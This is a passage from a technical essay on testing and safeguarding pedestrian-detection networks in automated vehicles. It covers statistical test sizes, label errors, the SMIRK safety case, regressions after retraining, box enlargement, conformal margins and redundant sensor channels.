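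Of all these remedies, Cheng's comes closest to giving a safety requirement its own part of the network. Developers can retrain the critical head without changing what the vehicle detects farther away. But the method divides the network by area rather than by hazard, so if the detector also recognised children, trucks and cones, these classes would still share the parameters of the critical head and the frozen backbone.

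The guarantee also applies only to the training data, and Sagawa and colleagues' networks show that performance on training data can be a poor guide to performance on new images. Cheng offers a second version of the loss that includes small disturbances of the features, so that similar inputs also get correct boxes. In the first trial, some networks already had zero loss under these disturbances before any special training, so the disturbances were too small to show what the training adds.

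Freezing the backbone is also risky, because the new head can only use features that the backbone already extracts. Delzer and Bender provide some evidence from a related method, which retrains only the last layer on equally large groups. With 8 images per group, it raised the worst group's score from 12.0% to 50.0% on one dataset, but only from 1.0% to 1.5% on another. With 93 images per group, on a medical dataset, it reached 70.8%, the highest of any method there. The failures may therefore come from too few examples as well as from missing features. For children at dusk, developers would have to check whether there are enough examples and whether the backbone extracts the features needed.

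### More data and larger models

Some researchers doubt that rare groups need special training. They argue that a network trained on enough varied data should get better at recognising rare objects as it improves overall.

More data can help even if the average loss remains the same. In the example of 100,000 pedestrians, collecting ten times as much data raises the number of children at dusk from 100 to 1,000, though they are still 0.1% of the set, so their share of the loss doesn't change. If the gap between training and testing shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, the rule of thumb that Sagawa and colleagues use, it falls to about a third. More data helps most when the network already fits its training images but fails on new ones, which is also when reweighting helps least.

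*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) compared small and large networks trained on the average loss. Larger networks never did worse on the worst group, but they did better only if they were pretrained, meaning they had already learned from a different, usually much larger dataset. On Waterbirds, the largest pretrained ResNet tested made about 18% fewer errors on the worst group than the smallest. On CelebA, even pretrained networks stayed about the same as size increased. Pham and colleagues recommend large pretrained models when the groups are unknown, but still prefer group DRO when developers have group labels.

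The strongest support from driving comes from FOMO-3D, a 2026 detector that combines lidar with two large vision models. OWLv2, trained on more than 10 billion image-text pairs, finds objects from a written description. The other model estimates distances from a single image. Yang and colleagues tested the detector on all 18 nuScenes classes, which include separate classes for children and adults. The table compares its average precision (AP) with that of the best earlier method for rare classes.

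| Objects | Earlier method | FOMO-3D |
|---|---|---|
| Common classes | 77.9 | 79.9 |
| Rare classes | 20.0 | 27.6 |
| Adults | 87.7 | 90.7 |
| Children | 8.8 | 29.8 |

To find the cause, Yang and colleagues replaced OWLv2, which was trained on a large general dataset, with a model trained only on driving images, in which the same classes are rare. AP for the rare classes fell from 27.6 to 12.2, while AP for the common classes stayed at about 80. The general dataset therefore more than doubled AP for rare classes with almost no loss on common ones, which reweighting often fails to do.

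Even so, the AP for children is 29.8, far below the 90.7 for adults. Part of this gap may matter less for safety. In one scene, a lidar-only detector labels a child as an adult, which counts as an error in both classes, although a vehicle would presumably brake for either. FOMO-3D is also too slow to run in a moving vehicle. Yang and colleagues suggest using it to label training data, or training a smaller network to imitate the large models, but they have not yet shown how much of the accuracy gain these approaches would preserve.

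Text descriptions help with rare kinds of objects, but a hazard may instead depend on the light or the weather. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained detectors only on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and at night. They wrote in November 2026 that how well modern detectors cope with such changes was still insufficiently characterised.

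Developers also can't control which hazards benefit from general improvement. FOMO-3D did better than the earlier method on nine of the ten classes for which Yang and colleagues give separate results, but AP for objects that people push or pull fell from 58.1 to 50.0.

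## Testing each requirement, and testing again after retraining

No training method guarantees that a detector will meet a limit on new images, so developers have to test each limit separately. A lower limit takes more testing, and the earlier results may no longer hold after the network is retrained.

### How many encounters a limit takes

Suppose a detector misses each child with probability $p$, and a tester observes $n$ independent encounters. The probability of seeing no miss at all is $(1-p)^n$. If the tester does see none, every value of $p$ that gives this outcome a probability below 5% becomes implausible. The largest remaining value is the 95% upper limit on the miss rate:

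$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a network detects 100 children without a miss, its miss rate could still be 3%. Showing that a network meets the limit Pai derived for the taxiway sign, $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per encounter (see "Turning a hazard into a requirement on the network"), takes about 15,000 encounters without a miss. Twenty driving situations and 10 perception conditions make 200 combinations. If each combination has this limit, the total is 3 million encounters.

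A large fleet can collect enough examples of the common combinations. Suppose 1,000 vehicles each drive 10 hours a day and meet 10 crossing pedestrians an hour. If one pedestrian in 100 is a child at dusk, the fleet meets 15,000 such children in about two weeks. If a combination accounts for only one pedestrian in 100,000, the fleet needs 41 years to meet 15,000 examples.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) uses the same formula for test drives. The required distance is $-\ln \alpha$ divided by the permitted rate of hazardous behaviour, where $\alpha$ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. If hazardous behaviour occurs before the vehicle has covered that distance, the vehicle fails, and the testers may not keep driving until the average improves. A test planned from the start to allow one miss would take about 23,700 encounters instead of 15,000. If the testers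 extend the test to 23,700 only after seeing a miss, a detector whose miss rate is exactly at the limit passes with a probability of 7.6% instead of 5%.

### False passes and false failures

A 5% chance of wrongly passing is small for one test but adds up over 200 tests. The table shows what happens if a detector has the same true miss rate in all 200 combinations and the tester observes 15,000 encounters for each.

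| True miss rate | Chance of passing one test | Expected passes out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| At the limit | 5% | 10 |
| Half the limit | 22% | 45 |
| A tenth of the limit | 74% | 148 |
| A hundredth of the limit | 97% | 194 |

If the detector is slightly above the limit for every combination, nearly 10 of the 200 still pass, and a report that lists only the passes would look reassuring. To keep the chance of any false pass across all 200 tests below 5%, the tester needs about 41,500 encounters per combination, or 8.3 million in total.

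The opposite error is more common. A detector ten times better than required fails about 52 of the 200 tests, because a single miss is enough to fail. The developers may then retrain a network that already met its limits. Allowing a few misses reduces this problem but takes more encounters.

### What counts as one trial

Misses in successive video images are rarely independent, as in the taxiway example, so 15,000 video images usually provide less evidence than 15,000 independent trials. At 30 images per second, 500 one-second encounters produce 15,000 images. In the worst case, each encounter counts as one trial, and 500 encounters without a miss support a limit of only 0.6%, 30 times the target. If the test produces no misses, the tester also can't measure how strongly misses cluster.

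Whole encounters can also be statistically dependent. For example, a test vehicle that passes the same school every evening may meet the same children in the same light. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) points out that common statistical methods assume independent events and a constant failure rate, and that software updates and changing environments can violate these assumptions.

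A measured failure rate also depends on the mix of conditions in the test. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, describes the measured rate as a proxy, because nobody knows exactly how often each input occurs on the road. Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians in glare and 0.1% of all others. If glare affects 0.3% of the test encounters, the measured miss rate is 0.13%. On a road where glare affects 3% of encounters, the true rate is 0.40%. Burton adds that lower targets require more exact estimates, so a mismatch that hardly matters at a limit of 5% can determine whether the detector passes at 0.02%.

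### Wrong labels

A count of misses is only as accurate as the human labels it is based on. If the miss rate must not exceed $2 \times 10^{-4}$, one wrong label in 5,000 affects the count as much as the largest permitted number of misses.

Common datasets are much less accurate than that. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people search four datasets again for objects, with at least 11 annotators judging the class of each one. The original labels left out 11.1% of the visible objects in the street scenes of Cityscapes and 41.5% in KITTI, though the KITTI figure includes objects in regions that the dataset deliberately excludes from scoring. The new labels still left out 3.8% in Cityscapes and 11.6% in KITTI.

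Many of the unlabelled objects are small or ambiguous. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only clear cases at least 40 pixels tall, missing labels in Cityscapes came to 3.6% of the original number of labels, badly placed boxes to 2.1% and wrong classes to 0.09%. Even the wrong-class rate is more than four times the limit. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) describes a re-check of KITTI that raised the number of labelled pedestrians from 896 to 1,567. The label errors amounted to anywhere from 4% to 76% of the original labels, depending on the minimum size and certainty required to count a pedestrian.

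Label errors can make a detector look worse or better than it is. If an annotator labels a post as a pedestrian and the detector correctly reports no pedestrian, the test counts a miss. People can correct this by rechecking every reported miss. But if the annotator and the detector both miss a child in dark clothes, the test records no error, and there is no disagreement to check. Annotators most often leave out small, partly hidden and crowded objects, which are also hard for detectors, so a test with ordinary labels can give its best results for the objects on which those results are least reliable.

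Changing the labels can even reverse the ranking of two detectors. On KITTI, RT-DETR, which was trained on the original labels, had an average precision of 78.5 when scored against those labels and 27.3 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from text descriptions, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, overtaking RT-DETR. Penquitt and colleagues conclude, however, that rankings stay largely stable across their datasets.

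Software can help find label errors, but reviewers have to check many false alarms. On Cityscapes, reviewing every box that didn't match an original label would have uncovered 99.6% of the known label errors, but only 1.5% of those boxes pointed to a real error. Reviewing only the boxes with the highest confidence raised that share to 28% but found only 44% of the errors. To test against a strict limit, developers probably need several independent annotators or a second sensor that shows where people were.

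### The SMIRK safety case

The most complete public example of testing requirement by requirement is SMIRK, a simulated emergency braking system for pedestrians. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues released the software and its whole safety case with *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), so outsiders can check the argument against the numbers. They followed AMLAS, a University of York method that prescribes 34 pieces of evidence for a machine-learning component.

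The operational design domain is deliberately easy: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar reports an object less than 4 seconds from a collision, the camera network YOLOv5 decides whether it is a pedestrian. A second network, the safety cage, then rejects images that look unlike the training data, to prevent "ghost braking" for objects such as traffic cones.

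The hazard analysis lists two hazards, missed pedestrians and ghost braking, and Borg and colleagues derived separate requirements for each. They adapted most of the numbers from Gauerhof and colleagues' work on a pedestrian crossing and took the 93% below from an example in AMLAS. A separate team ran the final tests on three simulated figures the developers had not used: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker.

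| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% (requirement) or 3% (results) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the system with the safety cage meets every requirement, but the last row contradicts this. The written requirement allows at most 1% of the sequences to contain more than one miss. Borg and colleagues apply a limit of 3% in their results, and the measured rate is 2.3%. The detector alone meets the 1% limit but produces too many false alarms. With the requirements as written, neither version passes all four rows.

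The limits are also loose. A 7% miss rate per image is a poor guide to how often SMIRK misses a pedestrian altogether, especially since once the safety cage rejects an object, that object stays rejected.

The team also tested slices of the data. The table gives the number of images with a pedestrian and the number of those in which the system missed the pedestrian.

| Slice | Images | Missed by detector alone | Missed with safety cage |
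|---|---|---|---|
| All | 202,712 | 4,255 | 7,017 |
| Closer than 50 m | 86,856 | 165 | 2,927 |
| 50 to 80 m | 65,330 | 45 | 45 |
| Partly outside the image | 1,031 | 165 | 226 |
| Construction worker | 67,609 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Businesswoman | 67,569 | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 | 4,329 |

The child slice was one of two that stood out, so the team repeated the analysis for that slice within 80 metres and found 294 misses in 50,696 images, or 0.6%. Nearly all the other misses were farther away, where the requirements don't apply. The 80-metre limit is reasonable because a car travelling at 70 km/h is 78 metres from an object it will reach in 4 seconds.

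That explanation does not apply to pedestrians partly outside the image. The system missed 22% of them, about three times the 7% limit, although that limit is set for all pedestrians within 50 metres as a group, not for individual slices. Borg and colleagues recorded the weakness in a log of known errors, as AMLAS prescribes, and called it expected. They describe children as the most troublesome slice, but the miss rate for pedestrians partly outside the image was much higher. That slice also includes people entering the camera's view from the side, as a child stepping off the kerb close to the vehicle would.

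There is less evidence than the large number of images suggests. All the images of the child show one figure, a boy in jeans and a sweatshirt, in 616 scripted scenarios that differ in speed, angle and position. Even with no misses, 616 independent scenarios would support an upper limit on the miss rate no lower than 0.5%, and that limit would apply only to that boy.

There were even fewer tests of the complete system. The team chose 25 scenarios with a pedestrian from 2,430 combinations of settings, so that every pair of settings occurred at least once. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. Braking correctly in all 25 tests is still consistent with a failure rate of about 11%.

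### Searching for weak slices

SMIRK's team chose its slices by hand. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026), a paper from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, proposes choosing test images by risk and reporting where there is little evidence. A language model generates candidate risky conditions, engineers review them, and each condition gets a weight based on severity, exposure, how hard detection is, and how easily people might over-trust the system. Testers receive the images with the highest total weight first.

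In a trial with 1,000 street images, 98.5% of the 200 chosen images contained a missed pedestrian in a risky condition, compared with 34.0% of a random 200. The gain is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all risky images exposed a failure even when picked at random. Only 366 of the 1,000 images belonged to any risky condition, and the other 634 couldn't count as successes. A random 200 would therefore include about 73 risky images, and 68 images in the random sample contained a miss in a risky condition. The detector was also very small and missed 95.5% of the pedestrians in that sample.

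The reporting rule is more useful than choosing images by risk. The 1,000 images included only 2 taken at night and 3 with glare, and choosing by risk can't add more. Hüger therefore asks testers to publish their results and state which risky conditions have too little data to support a conclusion. Choosing by risk also produces a deliberately unrepresentative sample, which helps testers find failures but can't be used to estimate the miss rate on the road.

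Automatic search can look for combinations that nobody listed as a slice. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, start from attributes that safety experts would recognise, such as age, clothing colour and how much of a person is hidden. Their method works as follows:

1. CLIP, a network that compares images with text, tags each object with the attributes.
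2. A search program calculates the error rate for every attribute and every pair of attributes.
3. It ranks the slices by error rate and size, normally keeping those with at least 1.5 times the average error.
4. A correction accounts for wrong tags, and the final list combines the results with and without it.

The correction matters because wrong tags dilute a weak slice. Suppose CLIP is right for 60% of the pedestrians it tags as children and for 98% of those it tags as adults. The detector misses 20% of the tagged children and 5% of the tagged adults. If its errors don't depend on whether a tag is right, the true miss rate for children is

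$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.98 - 0.05 \times 0.40}{0.60 + 0.98 - 1} = 0.30$$

The researchers estimate the accuracy of the tags from 60 images per attribute. With so few images, the 60% could be anything from 47% to 72%, which puts the corrected miss rate between 38% and 26%. A larger concern is the assumption that tagging errors and detection errors are independent. A small, dark figure is hard for CLIP to tag and for the detector to find, and Gannamaneni and colleagues report that the assumption doesn't always hold.

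The method was tested on portraits of celebrities, for which correct tags exist. An image classifier meant to recognise a person made errors on 5.6% of the portraits overall but on 69% of those showing women wearing hats. CLIP's tags gave an estimated error of 38% for that slice, and the correction raised the estimate to 61%. CLIP does less well on pedestrians in street scenes, where people are often small, dark or partly hidden.

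This search covers only the attributes on its list. Other programs group images by similarity instead, so they could find weaknesses nobody imagined, but people may not be able to interpret the groups. One such program, DOMINO, put 64% of the classifier's errors into a single group whose description was too generic to act on.

A slice can also look weak by chance. Nine yes-or-no attributes produce 162 slices of one or two attributes, or 834 if slices of three are included. Developers should confirm a weak slice on new images before retraining, and they need further new images afterwards to show that the retraining worked.

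Examining a network's internal features can also suggest slices to test. In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues looked for features of a pedestrian detector that responded to the lower half of the body. One feature was active for 85% of the pedestrians in normal images but for only 5% when the researchers covered their legs. The detector still recognised at least one woman whose legs were covered, so the drop doesn't prove that it misses pedestrians whose legs are hidden. But the drop gives testers a good reason to try images of children standing behind parked cars, which a count of misses over the whole test set would not have done.

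### Simulated encounters

A simulator can generate 15,000 encounters with children at dusk without putting anyone in danger. The labels are exact because the simulator sets the position of every object. If a fleet would need 41 years to record enough encounters with a rare combination, simulation may be the only way to get them.

SMIRK's simulated scenes contained only what the team had put there, and they hardly varied apart from moving clouds. The detector could learn to tell pedestrians from simple shapes only after the team added images of cylinders to the training data. Borg and colleagues warn that this lack of variety limits how far one can trust the tests for false alarms. A simulated test for ghost braking covers objects found on real roads, such as dustbins, statues and posters of people, only if somebody has modelled them.

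Images from a simulator also differ from those of a real camera. Burton and colleagues point out that lenses, filters and other processing can leave traces that a network comes to rely on. Image generators are an alternative to hand-built scenes, but Gannamaneni and colleagues caution that they can introduce their own biases. Penquitt and colleagues measured a similar gap in label-error detection, where programs that had worked well on artificial errors in earlier studies did poorly on real ones.

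To use simulated encounters as evidence for a limit, developers must show that the detector misses real children no more often than simulated ones. This is hard in the conditions where they need the simulator, because real encounters are scarce. Suppose the detector finds all 15,000 simulated children at dusk and all 300 real ones. The real encounters alone support a limit of only 1%. A detector that missed one real child in 500, ten times the required limit, would still have a 55% chance of finding all 300. The team would have to argue that the detector does no worse on real children at dusk, using physics or results from more common conditions where it can compare real and simulated images.

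Simulation needs less supporting evidence when it is used to find failures. If the detector misses a simulated child in a yellow raincoat, the team can use a real raincoat on a test track to check whether the failure also occurs there.

### When retraining breaks what worked

If the network performs poorly on one type of case in testing, developers might add images of that type to the training data and retrain it. Retraining can then make the network fail cases it passed before, because it uses shared parameters for different hazards.

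Research on model updates calls such a case a negative flip: the old model was right and the new one is wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) measures these regressions by the negative flip rate, the share of all $N$ test cases that flip in this direction:

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{old model right on case } i \text{ and new model wrong}\right]$$

A positive flip is a case that the old model got wrong and the new one gets right, and a negative flip is the reverse. The change in the overall error rate reflects only the difference between the numbers of positive and negative flips. The old detector missed 200 of the 10,000 pedestrians in the test set. If the new one misses 180, it may have corrected 20 misses and added none, or corrected all 200 and missed 180 pedestrians that the old one detected.

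Averages in research papers also leave open whether one version of a network misses people that another version found. RetinaNet missed 19 critical pedestrians when trained with the ordinary loss and 15 when trained with Lyssenko and colleagues' danger-weighted loss. The version trained with the ordinary loss could have found any number of those 15, from none to all.

Retraining on the old and new data together doesn't prevent regressions. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that classifiers retrained this way still have a high rate of negative flips, which are inputs that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. One likely reason is that equally good networks can have different weaknesses. An update can also cause regressions that an ordinary test doesn't reveal. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine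 Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes robustness negative flips, in which the new model loses the old one's resistance to small changes in the input.

SMIRK gives exact figures for the effect of adding a safety cage to a pedestrian system. This was not a retraining, but the safety cage can only remove detections, so every additional miss is a negative flip. There were 2,762 negative flips, or 1.4% of the images with a pedestrian. The construction worker appeared in 92% of them, and misses for that pedestrian rose from 54 to 2,600. All the negative flips occurred within 50 metres, where the car has the least time to brake.

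The change reduced false alarms within 80 metres from 330 to 23, as intended. A team that checked only for ghost braking would have considered it a success. The overall share of pedestrians found within 80 metres fell by less than two percentage points and stayed above its limit, so a team that checked only that figure would not have noticed a problem either.

### Training with fewer regressions

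*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) reviews the main ways of reducing negative flips:

- In distillation, the new model learns to match the old model's outputs as well as the labels.
- An ensemble combines several models, so that one model's peculiar errors have less influence.
- Constrained training sets a limit on the negative flip rate, which may be zero, and looks for the best model within it. In practice, researchers relax the limit into an additional term in the loss.
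- The developers can also keep the old model running and choose between the two predictions, or combine them, case by case.

Weight interpolation, the remedy in the 2023 paper on data updates, mixes the parameters of the old and new models. A mixture closer to the old model should introduce fewer new errors but also correct fewer old ones. Developers can also intervene earlier, when they choose which new examples people should label. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) covers this approach.

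Constrained training comes closest to a hazard-specific requirement, because developers could set one limit for children at dusk and a looser one for distant parked vans. But the constraint applies to the examples used in training, and Sagawa and colleagues' results suggest that a flip rate of zero on those examples would guarantee little on the road. With distillation, a new model that copies all the old model's outputs also copies the errors that the retraining was supposed to fix.

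Keeping the old model alongside the retrained one prevents one type of regression. If the vehicle reacts to every pedestrian that either model reports, it can't miss one that the old model would have found. But it also reacts to the false alarms of both, so two detectors with 200 false alarms each could produce up to 400 together. The vehicle also needs enough computing power to run both models. Another update would add another model, with its own false alarms.

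### What an update does to the evidence

Test results apply only to the detector that was tested. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation* requires a new test after the system has changed, and 15,000 encounters with the old detector do not count as trials of the new one. After retraining, a safety case built with AMLAS can keep its hazard analysis and operational design domain, but the developers have to renew the record of the training data, the training log, all the test results and the log of known errors.

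If developers recorded the sensor data, they can run the retrained detector on the same encounters within days instead of driving the distance again. This works as long as the camera hasn't changed and the test concerns detection alone. Recorded traffic can't respond if the new detector makes the vehicle brake earlier.

Recordings also become less useful for testing each time developers use them to improve the network. If a team finds that the network missed a child in the test recordings and adds similar images to the training data, the next test on those recordings partly measures what the network has memorised. SMIRK's simulator had only one construction worker, so if the team used that character to train a better safety cage, it would have no unseen construction worker to test on.

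If a team tests many candidates and releases one that passes, that one may have passed by chance, even if no test image ever enters the training data. Suppose a team trains 20 candidates, all exactly at the limit and with independent test results. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The team therefore needs to set aside encounters that it uses only once, to test the final candidate, and new ones for the next update.

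Some of the old evidence can carry over if the team counts flips. Every miss by the new detector is either one that the old detector also made or a negative flip, so

$$\text{new miss rate} \leq \text{old miss rate} + \text{negative flip rate}$$

If 30,000 encounters without a miss show with 95% confidence that the old detector's miss rate is at most $10^{-4}$, another 30,000 without a negative flip show that the new detector's miss rate is at most $2 \times 10^{-4}$. Confidence in this new limit is only 90%, because either of the two bounds behind it could be wrong. The method needs just as many encounters as a fresh test but much less labelling. People only have to check the places where the old detector reported a pedestrian and the new one didn't, plus a sample to confirm that the old detector's reports were real. The method suits small updates, because with a flip rate like the 1.4%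 in SMIRK, the old evidence can't help show that the new miss rate is below 0.02%.

Developers can't always finish this testing before they release an update. When a vehicle already on the road shows a dangerous weakness, as in Waymo's school-bus recall (see "Judging safety for the whole vehicle instead of hazard by hazard"), leaving the old software in place is also risky. Developers then have to weigh a known failure against regressions they have not yet had time to look for.

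## Compensating for network errors elsewhere in the vehicle

A network that does not meet one of its limits can still be part of a safe vehicle if other components compensate for its errors. Developers can enlarge the bounding boxes the network reports, add a second channel that detects the same objects, or add a monitor that warns when the network is likely to be wrong. None of these changes requires retraining the network, but an added component can cause regressions of its own, as SMIRK's safety cage did.

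### Enlarging the boxes

If a box leaves out part of a child, the planner may treat that part as free road. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, propose a fixed correction:

1. Run the trained detector on the training images and find every box that leaves out part of a labelled pedestrian.
2. Calculate how much wider and taller each of these boxes would have to be to contain the label.
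3. Store the largest width factor and the largest height factor.
4. On the road, enlarge every reported box by these two factors.

In one example, three boxes need width factors of 1.9, 1.8 and 1.0 and height factors of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0. Using the largest factors, the software then makes every box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as tall, including the third, which needed no change.

Cheng and colleagues translated their safety argument into logic and checked it with a theorem prover. The first version assumed that the enlarged boxes contain every label in the training data and that the training data represent the operational design domain. It failed because the proof also needed the labels to contain the actual pedestrians. The assumption about representative data is extremely strong, as they acknowledge, because it means that whatever holds for the network on the training images holds everywhere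 the vehicle drives. Detectors usually place boxes better on images they were trained on, so the stored factors may be too small for new images.

Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, replace the measured factor with a worst case. If the overlap score of a box and its object is at least $\alpha$, the box is certain to contain the object after growing by the factor

$$k = \frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

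For an overlap of 0.5, the enlargement factor is 3. In the worst case, the box covers exactly the left half of an object. Its right edge then has to move outward by one full box width to cover the rest of the object, and because the box grows evenly on both sides, it ends up three times as wide.

The researchers also measured the factors that a small detector needed for cars in simulated images. The table applies their results to a correctly detected parked car, 1.8 metres wide, that the vehicle is about to pass at a distance of 1 metre.

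| Rule for an overlap of at least 0.5 | Factor | Apparent width of the car | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average measured factor | 1.08 | 1.9 m | 0.9 m |
| Average plus three standard deviations | 1.43 | 2.6 m | 0.6 m |
| Average plus six standard deviations | 1.78 | 3.2 m | 0.3 m |
| Largest measured factor | 2.26 | 4.1 m | None (0.1 m too little) |
| Worst case | 3.00 | 5.4 m | None (0.8 m too little) |

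With either of the last two rules, the vehicle would have to stop or swerve for a car that is not in its way. Even a factor of six standard deviations is smaller than the largest one measured, so it would have left part of at least one car in the training images uncovered.

Planners usually keep some distance from every box, and Schuster and colleagues count this buffer toward the margin. For the largest car that German law allows, measured along its 7.43-metre diagonal, a half-metre buffer only reduces the worst-case enlargement factor from 3 to 2.87. The buffer helps much more with pedestrians. A child 50 cm wide can stick out of a box with an overlap of 0.5 by at most 25 cm, so the half-metre buffer covers the child without enlarging the box.

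Enlargement therefore addresses the hazard of passing too close to a detected object, mostly when the object is long. The proof concerns boxes in the camera image, so it doesn't help if the detector places the child at the wrong distance. It also requires an overlap of at least $\alpha$ for every object, which nobody can guarantee for new images.

### Margins with a statistical guarantee

Developers can also choose a failure rate they would accept and calibrate the margin to it. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, do this with $n$ labelled images that played no part in training. For each margin $\lambda$, they calculate the loss $L_i(\lambda)$, which can be the share of objects in image $i$ that the enlarged boxes don't fully contain. They then take the smallest margin for which

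$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda) + 1\right) \leq \alpha$$

The added 1 allows for every box in the next image failing. If that image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, and all the images are independent, its expected loss is at most $\alpha$. This holds for any detector and any number of calibration images that can satisfy the formula. With 2,500 images and a limit of 5%, the losses can total at most 124. A limit of 1 in 5,000, the figure for the taxiway sign, requires at least 4,999 images without a failure.

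The guarantee covers the average over all images. If 1% of the images show a child at dusk, the boxes could fail for all of these children without exceeding a 5% limit on failures. Developers can calibrate a separate margin for each class, as *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes, but then each class has fewer calibration examples. The vehicle also has to select the right margin. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) therefore starts with a set of likely classes that should include the right one 99% of the time. A margin for children at dusk would need labels for that group and a reliable way to recognise it on the road.

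Calibration can greatly increase the share of detected objects that fit entirely within their boxes. In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023), the original boxes fully contained only 10.6% of the signals that the detector found, and the enlarged ones about 90%, as intended. How much the boxes must grow depends heavily on the detector. With a limit of 10%, Andéol and colleagues had to enlarge DETR's boxes by an average factor of 1.3 to contain whole objects, and YOLOv8's by 3.9. Some combinations of settings produced boxes as large as the image. Wrong labels can also inflate the margin, because the boxes must contain whatever the annotator drew.

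Andéol and colleagues report the size of the boxes, but not how often a vehicle would brake for them. Enlarged boxes are likely to make the vehicle too cautious. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) notes that motion planners which overestimate collision risk have this problem and may stop moving altogether, which is known as the "freezing robot" problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-based Risk Object Identification via Conformal Risk Tube Prediction* (2026) counts braking alerts and reports fewer needless ones with calibrated risk regions. But those regions describe where and when an object becomes dangerous, so the result is weak evidence about enlarged boxes.

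### Objects that have no box

A margin cannot protect a child the detector missed. To include missed objects in the guarantee, Andéol and colleagues first calibrate the confidence threshold, lowering it until the detector misses few enough objects. Their method does not limit false alarms.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured how many false alarms a detector produces when its misses are limited. They allowed YOLOv8 to miss an average of 20% of the objects in an image. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, it missed 28% to 36% at night. Separate thresholds for night images brought the rate back to 20%, but the detector then produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, too many for a vehicle to brake for each one. In a dataset with fog, rain, snow and sand, it produced only 1.6 to 6.2 per image. A miss rate of 20% per image is also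 twice the 10% that Pai derived from the limit of one lost taxiway sign in 5,000.

Using a separate threshold for each weather condition also requires the vehicle to recognise the weather, and Taylor and colleagues' camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog. They instead propose fixing $\lambda$, the number of false alarms that developers would accept to avoid one miss. The software then keeps a box if the estimated probability that it shows a real object is at least $1/(1+\lambda)$. If $\lambda$ is 99, it keeps every box with at least a 1% chance of being real. This makes explicit the trade-off between failing to brake and braking needlessly, but someone still has to choose $\lambda$, and the team has not yet added a guaranteed miss rate for each weather condition.

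### Adding a second channel

Suppose a camera network and a lidar network each miss 1 pedestrian in 100, and the vehicle brakes if either reports one. If their errors are independent, the probability that both miss the same pedestrian is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. This makes it appealing to split a strict requirement among several sensors, as one engineer interviewed by Habibullah and colleagues described. But the vehicle also brakes when either network raises a false alarm. The next table assumes that each network also reports 1 in 100 harmless objects as a pedestrian, and that all errors are independent.

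| The vehicle brakes if a pedestrian is reported by | Missed pedestrians | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A single channel | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two channels | 0.01% | 2% |
| Both of two channels | 2% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three channels | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Two channels reduce one hazard and roughly double the other. It takes a third channel to reduce both.

All these figures change if the channels tend to fail together. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, express this through the correlation $\rho$ between the errors, which is 0 for independent channels and 1 for channels that always fail together. If both channels have the same miss rate $p$, then

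$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\, p\,(1-p)$$

| Correlation | Pedestrians missed by both channels |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.25 | 1 in 390 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 170 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in most data, doubles the number of pedestrians that both channels miss.

A shared difficulty such as darkness or rain easily produces a much higher correlation. Suppose 1% of encounters take place in dark rain, where each channel misses half of the pedestrians. To average 1% overall, each channel misses about 0.5% in other conditions. Even if the errors are independent within each condition, both channels together miss

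$$0.01 \times 0.5^2 + 0.99 \times 0.005^2 \approx 0.0025$$

or about 1 pedestrian in 400, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24. In dark rain itself, the pair misses one in four. If the second channel were a radar that missed only 1% in those conditions, the pair would miss 1 in 200 there. For a specific hazard, it therefore matters less how many channels the vehicle has than whether one of them still works when that hazard occurs.

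### How independent the channels are

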